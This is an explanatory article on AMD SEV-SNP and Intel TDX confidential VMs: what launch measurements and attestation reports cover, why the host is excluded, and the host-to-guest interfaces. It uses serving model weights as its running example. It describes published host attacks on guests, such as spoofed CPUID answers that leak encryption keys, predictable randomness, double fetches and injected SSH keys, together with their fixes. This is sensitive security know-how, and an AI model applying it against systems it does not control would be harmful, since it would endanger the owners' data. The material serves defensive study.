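# The Untrusted Host of a Confidential VM: What Launch Measurements Leave Out

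## Confidential VMs and what their launch measurement covers

A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a virtual machine whose memory and registers the processor protects from the host that runs it. Cloud providers rent confidential VMs to customers who do not want the provider's software or staff to be able to read their data. On x86 servers, the two main technologies are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Both let a customer check over the network what software the VM started with before sending it any secrets. The check relies on the launch measurement, a hash that trusted hardware or firmware computes over the VM's initial contents. The hash does not cover the software outside the VM that starts it, supplies its devices and can stop it at any moment.

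### What the host does for an ordinary virtual machine

Three pieces of host software, together called the host stack, keep an ordinary virtual machine running. The hypervisor runs the virtual machine's code on the physical processor and takes back control when that code attempts an operation it cannot complete alone, or when a timer fires. The host kernel, often Linux, decides when each virtual processor gets time on a real one and which physical memory backs the virtual machine's memory. (In KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, the two are one program.) The device emulator, often a program called QEMU, imitates hardware. When the virtual machine reads from its disk, the emulator, which runs as a process on the host, fetches the bytes from a file and copies them into the virtual machine's memory. The software inside the virtual machine, including its own kernel, is called the guest.

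This work normally gives the host stack full access to the guest. Guest memory is part of host memory, and the device emulator maps it into its own address space to copy disk blocks in and out. When the guest pauses, the hypervisor can read its registers. The hypervisor also maintains the page tables that translate guest physical addresses into host physical addresses, so it can change which memory a running guest's addresses point to. A host administrator can write a guest's whole memory to a file. Disk encryption inside the guest does not help much, because the disk key is in that same memory. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the host traditionally has "unlimited access to guest data".

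A company that has trained a language model may want to serve it from rented machines. It needs to protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who copies them has the model. The company stores the weights as an encrypted file on a disk that the host provides and keeps the key on its own key server. The server releases the key only to a guest that has proved what software it started with, and the guest then decrypts the weights into its memory. This would do little to protect the weights on an ordinary virtual machine, because the host could read both the key and the decrypted weights.

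### How SEV-SNP and TDX close the guest's memory

AMD added these protections in stages. Its first version, SEV (2016), encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key, so a hypervisor that reads guest memory gets only ciphertext. SEV-ES (2017) also encrypts the guest's registers whenever the guest hands control to the hypervisor. Neither prevents the host from altering memory it cannot read. For example, a host could save a page's ciphertext and restore it later, and the guest would continue with stale data. SEV-SNP adds the rule that if a guest can read a private page, it must read the value it last wrote there (AMD, 2020). According to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*, AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, from 2021, were the first to support SEV-SNP.

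SEV-SNP enforces the rule with the Reverse Map Table, which has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory that virtual machines may use. Each entry records who owns the page and, for a guest's page, the guest address where it belongs. The processor checks the table on writes and blocks host writes to pages that a guest owns. Host reads need no check because they return ciphertext.

The host could still prepare a second physical page for the same guest address and switch between the two. To guard against this, the guest must confirm each page with a special instruction before using it. If the host later swaps in a page that lacks this confirmation, the guest's next access to it raises an exception. The defence works only if guest software never confirms the same address twice, so part of the integrity guarantee depends on the guest's own code.

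TDX instead relies on a program from Intel, the TDX module, which runs on the main processor in a special mode and in an isolated range of memory. The module's base specification (Intel, 2025) describes two sets of page tables. The host manages the tables for memory that the guest shares with it. The tables for private memory are encrypted with the guest's key, and the host can change them only by calling the module's functions. When an outside event interrupts the guest, the processor saves the guest's registers to a protected structure and loads synthetic values into them before the host regains control.

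Reshetova and Bilbao call the trusted layer between guest and host the security manager. In SEV-SNP, this is the firmware of the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the same chip, and in TDX it is the TDX module. The host still creates, schedules and destroys guests, but it has to go through the security manager for any operation that touches protected state.

The guest marks each page of its memory as private, which closes it to the host, or as shared, which leaves it open for communication. Both designs use an address bit as the marker. The guarantees above do not cover shared memory, which carries all data to and from emulated disks and network cards. AMD therefore recommends that guests encrypt their disks and use protocols such as HTTPS for network traffic. In the example, the encrypted weights file comes in through shared memory, and the decrypted weights should exist only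 in private memory.

The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the security claim to hold. For SEV-SNP, AMD includes the chip, the secure processor and the guest itself. It treats everything else, including the host's BIOS and hypervisor, plug-in devices and other virtual machines, as malicious and possibly conspiring. Intel's TDX white paper also excludes the cloud's operators. AMD says it excludes these components because customers want to keep data from the cloud administrator and limit their exposure to bugs in the provider's infrastructure, while Reshetova and Bilbao cite the host's large attack surface. Because the guest is trusted, a bug in the inference server can leak the model owner's weights even if every hardware protection works. The security claim does not cover availability, since the host may refuse to run the guest at all. AWS Nitro Enclaves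 include Amazon's hypervisor in the trusted computing base but exclude the customer's own virtual machine.

These are the vendors' descriptions of their designs. AMD's paper opens with a disclaimer that each description is a goal, with no guarantee that the products fully achieve it.

### One launch, from first page to released key

With SEV-SNP, the company's launch goes as follows.

1. The company assembles the guest: virtual firmware, a kernel, an initial file system and the inference program. The host receives all this unencrypted, so it must contain no secrets. The company computes the launch measurement it expects from these files.
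2. The host asks the secure processor to open a new guest and passes it a policy, which settles matters such as whether anyone may debug the guest. The firmware checks that the platform satisfies the policy and generates fresh random keys.
3. The host hands over the initial pages. The firmware adds each one to a running hash, encrypts it in place and assigns it to the guest.
4. The host closes the launch, which fixes the measurement. The company may attach a signed block that names the expected value, and the firmware accepts the block only if the two match.
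5. The guest starts. It generates a key pair and asks the firmware for an attestation report, a signed statement that carries the launch measurement, platform versions and settings. Into the request it puts a hash of its public key.
6. The guest sends the report and the public key to the key server.
7. The key server verifies the signature, the versions and the policy, and compares the launch measurement with the expected one. If all is in order it encrypts the weights key under the guest's public key and sends it back.

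A clean measurement is an attestation report whose signature verifies and whose launch measurement equals the expected value.

Without the hash of the public key in step 5, the host could forward a genuine report with its own public key attached, and the key server would encrypt the weights key to the host. The guest's request for the report passes through the host, but the host can neither read it nor change it undetected, because the firmware gave the guest secret communication keys at launch and the two sides encrypt, authenticate and number their messages. AMD's firmware specification also allows the host to ask for a report on the guest directly. In that case the firmware fills the field for guest data with zeros and marks the report as host-requested, so the host can't put a hash of its own key there.

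### What goes into the hash

The same specification gives the hashing rule. The digest starts at zero, and for each page the firmware computes, leaving out some bookkeeping fields:

`new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), page type, permissions, guest address)`

SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 384-bit output. Each round includes the previous round's result, so the final value depends on the pages' contents, addresses and order. The initial register state of each virtual processor is included as a separate page, but the firmware treats the two fields that scale and offset the guest's clock as zero.

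The firmware hashes some pages without their contents. If the host declares a page "unmeasured", the firmware hashes its type and address and puts zero in place of the contents. It does the same for a page of secrets that it writes itself. The host also fills in a page listing the guest's processor features. The firmware corrects insecure values on this page, but the measurement excludes its contents, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. The host cannot use these page types to hide a change to an ordinary page, because relabelling the page changes the digest.

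The configuration determines how much of the guest's software the hash covers. Ubuntu's *Confidential Computing with AMD* describes a QEMU option, `kernel-hashes=on`, that includes the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel command line in the measurement. If an operator turns it off, the measurement no longer covers those three inputs, even though the host supplies them, and a match gives the key server less evidence of what the guest is running. The company has to know which configuration its expected value comes from.

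In TDX this question comes up in nearly every deployment. Its launch measurement, MRTD, is also a SHA-384 hash built up page by page, but Intel's specification notes that the initial pages typically hold a virtual BIOS, and that the guest loads most of its code and data later. One function call records a page's address and a second one hashes its contents in 256-byte pieces; whoever builds the guest may skip the second call for pages that guest code will wipe anyway. For software that arrives after launch, TDX has four run-time measurement registers, which begin at zero. The guest extends one with a value *x*, usually the hash of the next program to load, by this rule:

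`new value = SHA-384(old value, x)`

Software in the guest cannot set a register back to an earlier value, so a program recorded in the chain stays there. However, the guest decides what to record. A verifier can trust the register for the kernel only if it trusts the firmware that did the recording, and MRTD is the evidence for that firmware. For the model owner, a match on MRTD alone would typically confirm the identity of a virtual BIOS but not show whether the inference server is the right one.

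### What the report contains

The two reports carry much the same kinds of information under different names.

| Information | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guest contents | Launch measurement | MRTD |
| Software loaded later | No field | Four run-time registers |
| Guest settings | Policy, including debugging and migration | Attributes and permitted processor features |
| Trusted platform code | Firmware and microcode versions | Processor security version; hash and version of the TDX module |
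| Helper virtual machines | Identifier of the migration agent | Hash of bound service guests |
| Values the host supplies at launch | 256 bits of host data | Identifiers for owner and configuration |
| Value the guest supplies | 512 bits, such as a key hash | Report data, such as a public key |

An SEV-SNP report also gives the processor model, an identifier of the individual chip (which the platform can blank out) and several hardware settings, such as whether two threads may share a core. The report is signed with either a key specific to the chip or one that AMD issues to the cloud provider. The chip's key depends on the firmware version, so old firmware cannot sign as if it were newer. In TDX, the module first produces a report that only the same machine can verify. A separate trusted program, usually the Quoting Enclave, checks this report and signs a version that outsiders can verify,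 called a quote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust relationships in confidential VMs, describes how the certificates behind that signature lead back to Intel.

A signature over the host data field proves that the host supplied the field's value at launch, but not that the value is true.

Neither report has a field for the hypervisor, the host kernel or the device emulator. The version numbers in the table are for the security manager and the processor. A host running standard QEMU and a host running a copy rewritten to attack its guests can produce reports with identical launch measurements and platform versions.

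The launch measurement also does not reflect changes to the guest after it starts. An SEV-SNP guest can request a report at any time, but the measurement in it was taken before the guest ran its first instruction. If an intruder takes over the inference server an hour after launch, the next report contains the same hash as the first. TDX has run-time registers, but they change only when guest software extends them, which an intruder has no reason to do.

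The weights file is also unmeasured unless the company builds it into the measured image or has the guest measure it. The host delivers the file after launch, so the guest must use its own cryptography to check that it is intact and current. The same applies to anything else the host supplies while the guest runs, including the time of day.

A report also doesn't show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. A valid TDX quote shows that it came from a genuine trust domain (Intel's term for a confidential VM) on a genuine Intel platform, but that platform could be in a guarded data centre or an attacker's laboratory. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes supplementing Intel's checks with evidence about the data centre itself. Physical access matters for the weights because AMD's threat model excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine, so an owner who relies on the report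 alone has to trust the site's physical security.

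## Why the host is left out of the measurement

AMD and Intel left the host stack out of the attestation report on purpose. Their documents and those of the Linux kernel developers supply most of the argument, which comes down to four premises:

1. A customer needs to measure only what it has to trust.
2. The processor denies the host access to the guest's private memory and registers, so the customer does not have to trust the host to keep them secret.
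3. Host software is large, changes often and belongs to the party that the customer does not want to trust.
4. A hash taken when the host boots would not show what the host did later.

If the first two hold, measuring the host is unnecessary. The other two are reasons to expect little from such a measurement anyway.

### How well the premises hold

What a customer has to trust depends on what it wants guaranteed. A company that only wants its weights kept secret can treat the host as an enemy. If it also wants the inference service to stay up, it depends on the host, which can stop the guest. The customer also doesn't get a hash of everything it trusts. For example, it can't hash the processor's circuits, so it relies on the manufacturer's signature. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, a routine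 called MCHECK that checks a TDX platform's configuration. MCHECK is undocumented and closed source, and the reviewers, who work at Google, did not have the code.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the hardware shuts the host out, and the same assessment tested that claim. Google reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module with Intel's help in mid-2025. The team found one flaw that let a host take over a guest completely, and four through which a malicious host or guest could leak the module's own memory. Intel has since fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers. Before the fix, a guest on the faulty module could still have produced a clean measurement. Version 1.5 also has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, because it supports live migration and virtual machines nested inside a guest. Removing the host from the trusted computing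 base leaves the customer more dependent on the security manager.

Hardware that works as designed may still not hide everything about guest memory. An SEV-SNP host can normally read the ciphertext of a private page, and AMD warns that the same plaintext at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. The host can therefore notice when a value in guest memory returns to an earlier value. The revision history in AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lists a ciphertext-hiding feature added in September 2023. Intel says a TDX host that tries to read private memory gets a fixed pattern.

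The objection to the host's size doesn't depend on suspecting the provider. Reshetova and Bilbao state that excluding the host does not imply it is malicious, only that a small trusted computing base is worth having. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on SEV-SNP, notes that a stray crash dump could expose a customer's data, and that a remote attacker can exploit harmless host software and turn it malicious. AMD assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor for SEV and SEV-ES, but for the later SEV-SNP it assumes one that may attack its guests.

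A host measurement would be hard to use because the host software is large and changes often. If a provider patched its kernels every few weeks, each patch would produce a new hash, and each customer would have to decide whether to accept it. The provider's ownership of the host is a weaker reason for leaving it out. It gives customers reason not to rely on the provider's claims about its software, but trusted hardware could measure that software without relying on those claims, as SEV-SNP and TDX already do for the guest.

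A hash taken at boot can't show how the host behaves later. The guest's launch measurement has the same limit, and customers still find it useful. The host's hash is also evidence, but it is weaker because the provider's administrators can change the host's software after boot. They need remote logins and a way to load new kernel code to run the host, whereas the model owner chooses the guest's software and can build it without either.

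### Not measured, not trusted, still able to do harm

A component is unmeasured if the report contains no hash of it, untrusted if the security claim is supposed to hold even when the component misbehaves, and harmless if nothing it does can damage the guest. Descriptions of confidential VMs often confuse these three properties. Leaving the host out of the measurement and the trusted computing base makes it unmeasured and untrusted, but does not prevent it from damaging the guest.

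The processor is trusted without being hashed, and a component that is measured can still cause trouble. For example, a verifier may approve the hash of host-supplied ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the guest, without understanding what they make the guest kernel do. Kleen and Reshetova raise this problem in "Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux* Guest Kernel Security Specification". They also explain that the TDX module and the processor guard the guest's memory and registers, but cannot stop attacks through the channels that guest and host normally use to communicate, which are shared memory and the guest's requests to the host. The TDX module passes most of those requests through, and the host decides what to answer.

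Reshetova and Bilbao divide harmful input into two kinds. Malformed input breaks the rules of the interface, for example by giving a length greater than that of the buffer it describes. If the guest kernel does not check for this, the host may be able to take control of the kernel. Malicious input follows the rules but has a value chosen to weaken the guest, such as a false time or predictable data for its random number generator. When the host sends input can also be part of an attack.

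A guest needs different defences against invalid values and plausible but false ones. It can catch a length that does not fit by checking carefully, but it cannot tell a false time from a true one by inspection, so it needs a time source that the host does not control. Trusted hardware can sometimes do the checking. For example, a host that understates the size of a processor save area can cause a buffer overflow in the guest, and AMD's secure processor can correct that value.

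For the model owner, malformed input is the more direct threat to the weights. A host that uses it to gain control of the guest kernel can read the decrypted weights from private memory, because the kernel has legitimate access to them. The host can do this without breaking the encryption or changing the launch measurement. Linux's usual threat model covers attackers in user programs, on the network and at a few hardware ports, but not a host that controls the guest kernel's communication with most hardware.

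### Platform versions and settings

Most of the report's information about the platform consists of version numbers and settings, not hashes. A hash identifies exact bytes, and anyone who has those bytes can recompute it. To accept a version number, which the manufacturer assigns, the customer has to believe that AMD or Intel signed the right software and raised the number when it fixed a flaw.

A version number lets a verifier set a minimum, so the customer does not need a list of acceptable builds. Under Intel's scheme, each trusted component has a security version number, and the platform counts as up to date if every number reaches the threshold that the component's author publishes. When Intel fixes a serious flaw, it may start a TCB recovery, after which attestation shows whether a platform has the update. The customer still depends on the manufacturer to find out about flaws and react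 to them.

On SEV-SNP, the host can set the version that appears in the report. The Linux kernel documentation describes the command for this. It also describes a second command, which commits the installed firmware and prevents a return to an earlier committed version. A provider could, for instance, install new firmware across many machines while reporting the old version until the update is complete. It should not be able to report a newer version than the one installed, because the signing key depends on the version.

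A version number is not detailed enough to report some fixes. Sampat's *Introduce SNP_VERIFY_MITIGATION command* describes a command that lets the host have AMD's firmware start the mitigation for a particular vulnerability and then check its status. The Linux kernel documentation (2026) lists a matching interface dated June 2026. Showing the mitigation status to a host administrator would not help a remote customer, but the current SEV-SNP report format has fields for the mitigations at launch and at present, according to NewReleases' *google/go-sev-guest v0.14.0*, the release notes for a library that reads these reports.

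A key server should check a guest's settings separately, and as carefully as the launch measurement, because a matching measurement does not imply that the settings are safe. AMD's firmware has a command that decrypts guest memory for debugging. If the guest's policy permits debugging, the host may be able to read the weights even though the launch measurement matches exactly. Migration settings matter for a similar reason. In SEV-SNP, a separate virtual machine called the migration agent handles the transfer of a guest's state to another machine, so AMD counts it as part of the guest's trusted computing base. Intel describes the guest's attributes and its owner's identity as unmeasured, although the attestation report includes them.

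None of this evidence covers the host stack. The model owner can use the microcode version to check that a known processor vulnerability is fixed, but not to find out who can log in to the host.

### What the vendors declare out of scope

Denial of service is the main exclusion. AMD guarantees that a guest cannot lock up the physical machine, because the hypervisor can always regain control, but not that the guest will get any time to run. Intel takes the same position for TDX. The host allocates processor time, memory and network access, so guaranteeing a guest's availability would require taking some of that control away from the host.

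Kleen and Reshetova recommend that a TDX guest kernel halt if it detects corruption. This gives the host another way to stop the guest, but the host could already do that, and a halted kernel leaks less than one that continues with bad data. The model owner has to accept that some attacks on the weights will show up as outages. Kleen and Reshetova's threat model leaves out user programs that read host-controlled device data directly, so a diagnostic tool bundled with the inference server could create a vulnerability that the kernel's defences do not cover.

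| Threat | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Host refuses to run the guest | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Attacker removes memory chips and reads them | Covered | Covered |
| Attacker tampers with memory on a running machine | Out of scope | Some forms covered, replay excluded |
| Cache and timing side channels | Left largely to guest software | Left largely to guest software |

AMD and Intel take similar positions on side channels. AMD says its hardware does not specifically prevent attacks through processor data structures such as caches, and that sensitive code should be written to resist them. It offers optional protection for the branch predictor, which guesses where a program will go next. It does not try to stop a host from working out which program a guest runs, because it considers a customer's data usually more sensitive than its code. Intel (2026) responded to a paper on cache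 behaviour and timing by referring developers to its guidance for software inside the guest. Reshetova and Bilbao, by contrast, include side channels in the attack surface that guest kernel developers have to consider.

Intel's white paper describes more protection against physical attacks than AMD's does. It lists capturing, modifying and relocating memory contents among the attacks that TDX helps defend against, but excludes replay. Intel later claimed less. Its *TEE.fail* (2025) concerns researchers who put a device on the memory bus, recorded ciphertext and built a dictionary for translating predictable values back into plaintext, a type of attack that Intel kept out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* likewise announces no mitigation for an attack that needs access to the motherboard. A model owner should not expect updates to remove the risk from a data-centre worker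 with a memory-bus device.

### The case for attesting the host

Critics of excluding the host can argue that customers already trust it in practice. The host can send the guest hostile input, watch for side channels and exploit any flaw in the security manager. Most customers escape these attacks because their provider does not attempt them. If the provider could prove that it runs an unmodified, fully patched hypervisor, an attacker would have to alter or exploit that software before attacking the guest. This proof would be most useful where the hardware offers no protection, as with many side channels. Swidowski and colleagues conclude from the flaws they found that confidential computing needs complementary security controls, though they do not propose host attestation.

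A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) could provide the evidence for host attestation. A TPM is a security chip with registers that work much like the run-time registers in TDX.

1. When the host powers on, its first firmware code hashes the next program and extends a TPM register with the result before running it. Each later stage does the same, up to the host kernel and hypervisor. The kernel can continue with programs it starts later, such as the device emulator.
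2. The model owner's key server sends the host a fresh random number. The TPM signs the register values together with this number, so the host cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the registers with a list of approved host builds.
4. The server releases the weights key only if the host's evidence and the guest's attestation report both pass.

Checking the host's TPM evidence would expose a provider that booted an outdated hypervisor or one with code added to spy on guests. It would not detect an intruder who exploits the approved hypervisor after it boots, or an administrator who misuses ordinary privileges. The key server would also need to verify that the TPM and the guest's processor are in the same machine, because a dishonest provider could otherwise send TPM evidence from a server running the approved hypervisor while running the guest on another.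 If only the provider's own inventory links the two, the customer still has to trust the provider.

Host attestation does not have to enlarge the trusted computing base. If the key server requires it in addition to the usual report, a host that fakes its attestation only passes an extra check. Host attestation becomes dangerous when the model owner relaxes another requirement because the host appears trustworthy, for example by accepting a guest kernel with weaker input checks.

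Another approach is to put a small part of the host inside the trusted computing base and verify it before it runs. *Confidential computing intro and threat model for x86 virtualization* (Christopherson, 2023) discusses pKVM, a version of KVM in which Secure Boot, a firmware feature that allows only signed software to run, verifies the host kernel image. The image includes a hypervisor that then takes privileges away from the rest of the kernel. A check of the guest's software before launch relies on this hypervisor, whereas an SEV-SNP or TDX customer checks a measurement after the guest has started. In June 2023, pKVM for x86 was still a proposal. AWS has pursued a related idea with its formally verified Nitro Isolation Engine.

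A small verified hypervisor has fewer places for bugs and stays in control after boot, which partly answers the objection to boot-time hashes. But it doesn't make the rest of the host trustworthy. The device emulator is still outside the trusted computing base and supplies the guest's disks and network cards, so the guest has to check what it receives from them.

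## The interface between guest and host

Reshetova and Bilbao define the attack surface of the Linux kernel in a confidential VM as any interface to the untrusted host that the confidential-computing technology does not protect. Values and events from the host reach guest code through these interfaces. The definition includes the files that the host loads at launch, which attestation can check. The other interfaces stay open for as long as the guest runs.

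### The channels

Kleen and Reshetova describe the channels for a TDX guest that runs Intel's modified Linux kernel. The TDX module imposes some of the limits in this table, while others hold only because the guest kernel enforces them on itself.

| Channel | What the guest uses it for | What limits the host |
|---|---|---|
| Port I/O | Talking to older devices through numbered ports | Kernel permits only a few ports, such as those of the clock chip |
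| Memory-mapped I/O (MMIO) | Reading and writing device registers that appear as memory addresses | Kernel opens a region only for an authorised device |
| PCI configuration space | Finding devices and learning how much address space each needs | Kernel blocks access to unauthorised devices |
| Model-specific registers | Reading and changing processor settings | TDX module handles or forbids some, host answers for the rest |
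| CPUID instruction | Asking which features the processor has | TDX module guarantees most answers |
| Hypercalls | Making requests directly to the hypervisor | Kernel uses only one of KVM's own hypercalls |
| Shared pages | Exchanging data with disks and network cards | Nothing limits the contents |
| Interrupts | Learning that a device or timer needs attention | TDX module blocks numbers 0 to 30, except non-maskable interrupts |

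An emulated device that uses direct memory access, which means reading and writing guest memory by itself, can reach only the shared pages.

Configuration space is dangerous because the kernel reserves address ranges for devices according to sizes that the host supplies there. Intel's developers therefore checked that these ranges cannot overlap each other or the guest's own memory. They considered model-specific registers less of a risk to memory safety, since the kernel mostly saves and restores single bits in them. Some of these registers control complicated features, such as hardware error reporting, and the developers turned most of those off.

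False CPUID results from the host can steer the guest kernel into code that nobody has hardened against a hostile host. When the TDX module doesn't handle a CPUID query itself, the kernel now passes the query to the host only if its leaf number is in the range reserved for software. For all other unhandled queries, the kernel uses zero as the result.

The host can also do damage by withholding interrupts. A guest's virtual processors send each other interrupts through the host, which can drop them, so the guest kernel has to notice the missing reply and stop.

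### How a guest reads a device register

An ordinary hypervisor handles a read from an emulated device by inspecting the guest's registers and putting the result in the right one. With a confidential VM it can do neither, so guest software has to pass on the request and accept the answer. Suppose a network driver wants to know how many receive queues its card has. Radev (2020), in *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines*, describes the sequence on AMD processors:

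1. The driver reads the register's address as if it were memory. The host has marked that address range in its page tables, so the processor raises an exception inside the guest, called #VC.
2. The guest's #VC handler works out what the interrupted instruction was trying to do. It writes the address and length of the read into the Guest Hypervisor Communication Block (GHCB), an unencrypted area of memory that both sides can access, and then hands control to the host.
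3. The host works out an answer, writes it into the GHCB and resumes the guest.
4. The handler copies the answer into the processor register where the driver expects it, and the driver continues with its next instruction.
5. The driver uses the number, for example to set up that many queues.

In TDX the exception is called #VE, and the TDX module raises it. The handler decodes the instruction and turns it into a TDVMCALL, a request that the module forwards to the host. If the handler does not accept the operation, the kernel halts. Some code that needs to run fast skips the exception and makes the TDVMCALL itself.

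In both designs, the guest chooses which register values to reveal but cannot check whether the host's answer is true. Kleen and Reshetova argue that the #VE handler needs no in-depth security audit because it is simple and doesn't itself consume the host's data. But the handler also controls what leaves the guest, and Radev found a serious flaw in that part of AMD's equivalent handler.

### Malformed input and malicious input

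Malformed input can harm the guest only if the guest has a bug. Suppose the card's specification allows eight queues and the host returns 5,000. A driver that has reserved eight slots but fills 5,000 will overwrite whatever follows them in memory. If the driver checks the number against the limit first, the same input does no harm.

A hostile host can attack a guest without exploiting a bug, by sending input that the guest treats as trusted. Berrangé, a Red Hat developer, gave an example in the mailing-list thread *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing* (Reshetova, 2023). Cloud guests commonly run cloud-init, which takes settings from the host at boot, including the SSH keys that let administrators log in. A hostile host can supply its own key, log in and perhaps copy the model weights, even though every part of the guest works as its programmers intended. Checking the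 key's format would not prevent this. Berrangé suggested fetching the settings from a source the customer trusts, such as an attestation server.

Attestation cannot help against malformed or malicious input, because the input changes constantly while the guest runs. Dunlap (2023, in *docs*) commented on a June 2023 draft of Reshetova and Bilbao's document that recommended defences against both. For malformed input, the draft recommended disabling features the guest does not need and then auditing and testing the remaining code. For malicious input, it recommended disabling the interface or making the guest resistant to whatever the host supplies. The published version omits these defences.

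The idea behind these attacks is older than confidential VMs. Radev traces it to Checkoway and Shacham, who in 2013 described "Iago attacks", named after the character in *Othello* who ruins his commander with false information. The attacks targeted applications that were protected from a hostile operating-system kernel. The kernel could not read the application's memory, but the application still made system calls and trusted the results. For instance, a program that requests new memory will normally use whatever address the kernel returns. If that address lies inside the program's own stack, the program overwrites its own data. In a confidential VM, the guest kernel relies on the host much as the application relied on the kernel.

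### Double fetches

A check also fails if the host can change a value after the guest has checked it. Suppose a guest has a private buffer of 2,000 bytes and the host announces a network packet through shared memory:

1. The guest reads the packet's length from the shared page, finds 1,500 and concludes that the packet fits.
2. The host changes the length in the shared page to 60,000.
3. The guest reads the length again to see how much to copy, and copies 60,000 bytes into the buffer.

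This is called a double fetch. The check itself is correct, and a test in which the host never changes the value will not reveal the error. The host does not have to interrupt the guest between the two reads, because it can run at the same time on another processor. The error can occur even if the source code contains only one read, since a compiler may read ordinary memory twice unless the programmer forbids it.

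The guest can avoid the problem by copying the value into private memory once, then checking and using only the copy. The copy can still contain false data, but the host can't change it after the check. The guest should also keep its own records out of shared memory. Kleen and Reshetova report that Linux developers did this for virtio, the standard interface for emulated devices. They moved the list of free entries in the virtio ring from shared memory, where the host could rewrite it, to private memory.

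### What the 2020 study achieved

Radev tried four manipulations on an AMD server with a modified hypervisor, using one guest protected by SEV and another by SEV-ES.

In the simplest attack, the host attached a virtual encryption accelerator to the SEV guest and reported that the processor had no AES instructions. The guest's kernel then sent its encryption work, including the keys, to the accelerator. Radev recovered the keys and the plaintext in all three tests. If a model owner's guest had decrypted the weights file through the kernel's encryption functions, the host would have received the key.

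The host could also make the guest's random values predictable by hiding the processor's random-number instruction and controlling the time-stamp counter. Linux uses such values to detect attacks that overwrite a stack. Radev made them predictable for the first eleven processes in 1,999 of 2,000 runs. Predictable values make other bugs easier to exploit, though they reveal no secrets directly.

A third manipulation let the host run code of its choice inside the SEV-ES guest. When the boot code checked whether the processor supported SEV, the host reported that it did not. The guest then treated all its data as unencrypted, so the host could overwrite the guest's stack. This worked in all 1,000 attempts.

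The last one used the device-read sequence described above. The #VC handler in the proposed Linux patches for SEV-ES did not check whether the address belonged to a device. If the host marked one of the guest's private pages as a device region, the handler passed the host any data the guest wrote there and accepted the host's values when the guest read from it. OVMF, a widely used virtual firmware, had the same flaw. In Radev's test, a program in the guest told the host which page to mark, so the test demonstrated the mechanism but not the theft of a secret from an uncooperative guest.

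Three of the four manipulations relied on a CPUID answer that would have been true on some real processor, so a check for impossible values would not have caught them. To fix these problems, Linux developers changed the handler to refuse device access to encrypted pages, and AMD's build scripts stopped including the drivers for the accelerator and for a host-supplied random-number device. Radev also wrote a patch that checks the reported processor features during boot.

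No SEV-SNP processor was available for the study. Radev expected SEV-SNP's page of processor features to stop the attacks on randomness and on the stack if guest software uses it, because the guest can then look up features without querying the host at run time. SEV-SNP also blocks host writes to private pages, which should stop the stack attack by itself. Radev understood the launch measurement to cover the feature page, but the finished design leaves out the page's contents, so a key server cannot tell from the measurement which features the host declared.

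### The dispute over hardening Linux

After the code that Radev attacked was fixed, kernel developers still had to decide what to do about the rest of the kernel. Reshetova of Intel wrote to the Linux developers in January 2023 that the guest kernel no longer trusts the hypervisor. She asked how Intel could best get their review of its threat model and its "hardening" of the code that a guest uses. Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's driver core, called this "a very funny threat model" and asked how realistic it was, given everything else a hypervisor can do to a guest. He also disliked the word "hardening", because kernel developers had for years been fixing bugs to cope with broken hardware.

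His more substantial objection was that Linux's PCI drivers cannot withstand malicious devices, because nobody designed them to. He suggested that devices should prove their identity as the processor does, or that confidential guests should have a new kind of bus for trusted devices. In the meantime, guests could use an existing Linux feature that lets a program decide whether the kernel may use a newly attached device. He also wanted to see working patches before spending time on the question.

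Romanovsky (2023), in *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing*, objected that a new threat model "invents" bugs that did not exist before, and pointed to a recent patch series that he thought had labelled correct behaviour a bug. He has a point by the old standard. A driver that accepts unchecked data from its network card isn't defective if the card is trusted hardware, but the same code becomes a security hole when an attacker writes the software that imitates the card.

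Gilbert, another Red Hat developer, answered most of Kroah-Hartman's points in Reshetova's thread. He wanted to secure only the few PCI drivers that a confidential guest needs. He said that device attestation was still in development and would not necessarily help with a virtual network card, which the hypervisor itself implements. A new bus, he argued, would reinvent PCI, and the existing authorisation feature did not solve the problem because a hostile device can claim any identity.

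Others in the thread proposed a weaker goal. Bottomley argued that a guest does not have to defeat every attack as long as it can detect interference, because customers could then have confidence in a provider they already trust to a limited extent. De Dinechin thought it enough for a guest to fail reliably when a device misbehaves. But stopping reliably is hard. Kleen and Reshetova point out that a Linux kernel that halts normally stops its other processors by sending them interrupts, which the host can drop, so those processors might keep running after the kernel has detected an attack. Kleen and Reshetova leave a full solution to future work.

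Kroah-Hartman's doubts are convincing for Linux as a whole, with its thousands of drivers, but much less so for a guest that needs little more than a disk and a network card. The practical problem is preventing the host from reaching the drivers that such a guest doesn't need.

### Driver allow-lists and smaller guests

Intel restricts this interface with a device filter in the guest kernel. Kleen and Reshetova's specification permits five kinds of virtio driver by default, including those for disks, network cards and the console, and blocks the rest. The kernel also blocks reads of unlisted devices' configuration space. A short list of ports prevents the host from activating old drivers that probe for hardware. The same approach applies to ACPI tables, but one permitted table is large and can contain a lot of functionality, which the developers had not yet audited.

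Such a list limits which driver code the host can attack, even when a device claims a false identity, which is the problem Gilbert raises. If a hostile device claims to be a permitted virtio disk, the kernel will connect it to the virtio disk driver, which developers have prepared for hostile input. The list therefore protects the guest only as well as the permitted drivers handle such input.

Leaving unneeded drivers out of the kernel is safer still, because no setting can bring them back. A single option on the kernel command line, `tdx_disable_filter`, turns off Intel's filter and removes the limits on ports. The TDX guest's virtual firmware measures the command line, so the model owner's key server can reject a guest that started with this option, but only if the server checks for it. The owner should also confirm that the guest's kernel contains the filter, since Intel was still submitting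 its changes to the main Linux kernel in January 2023.
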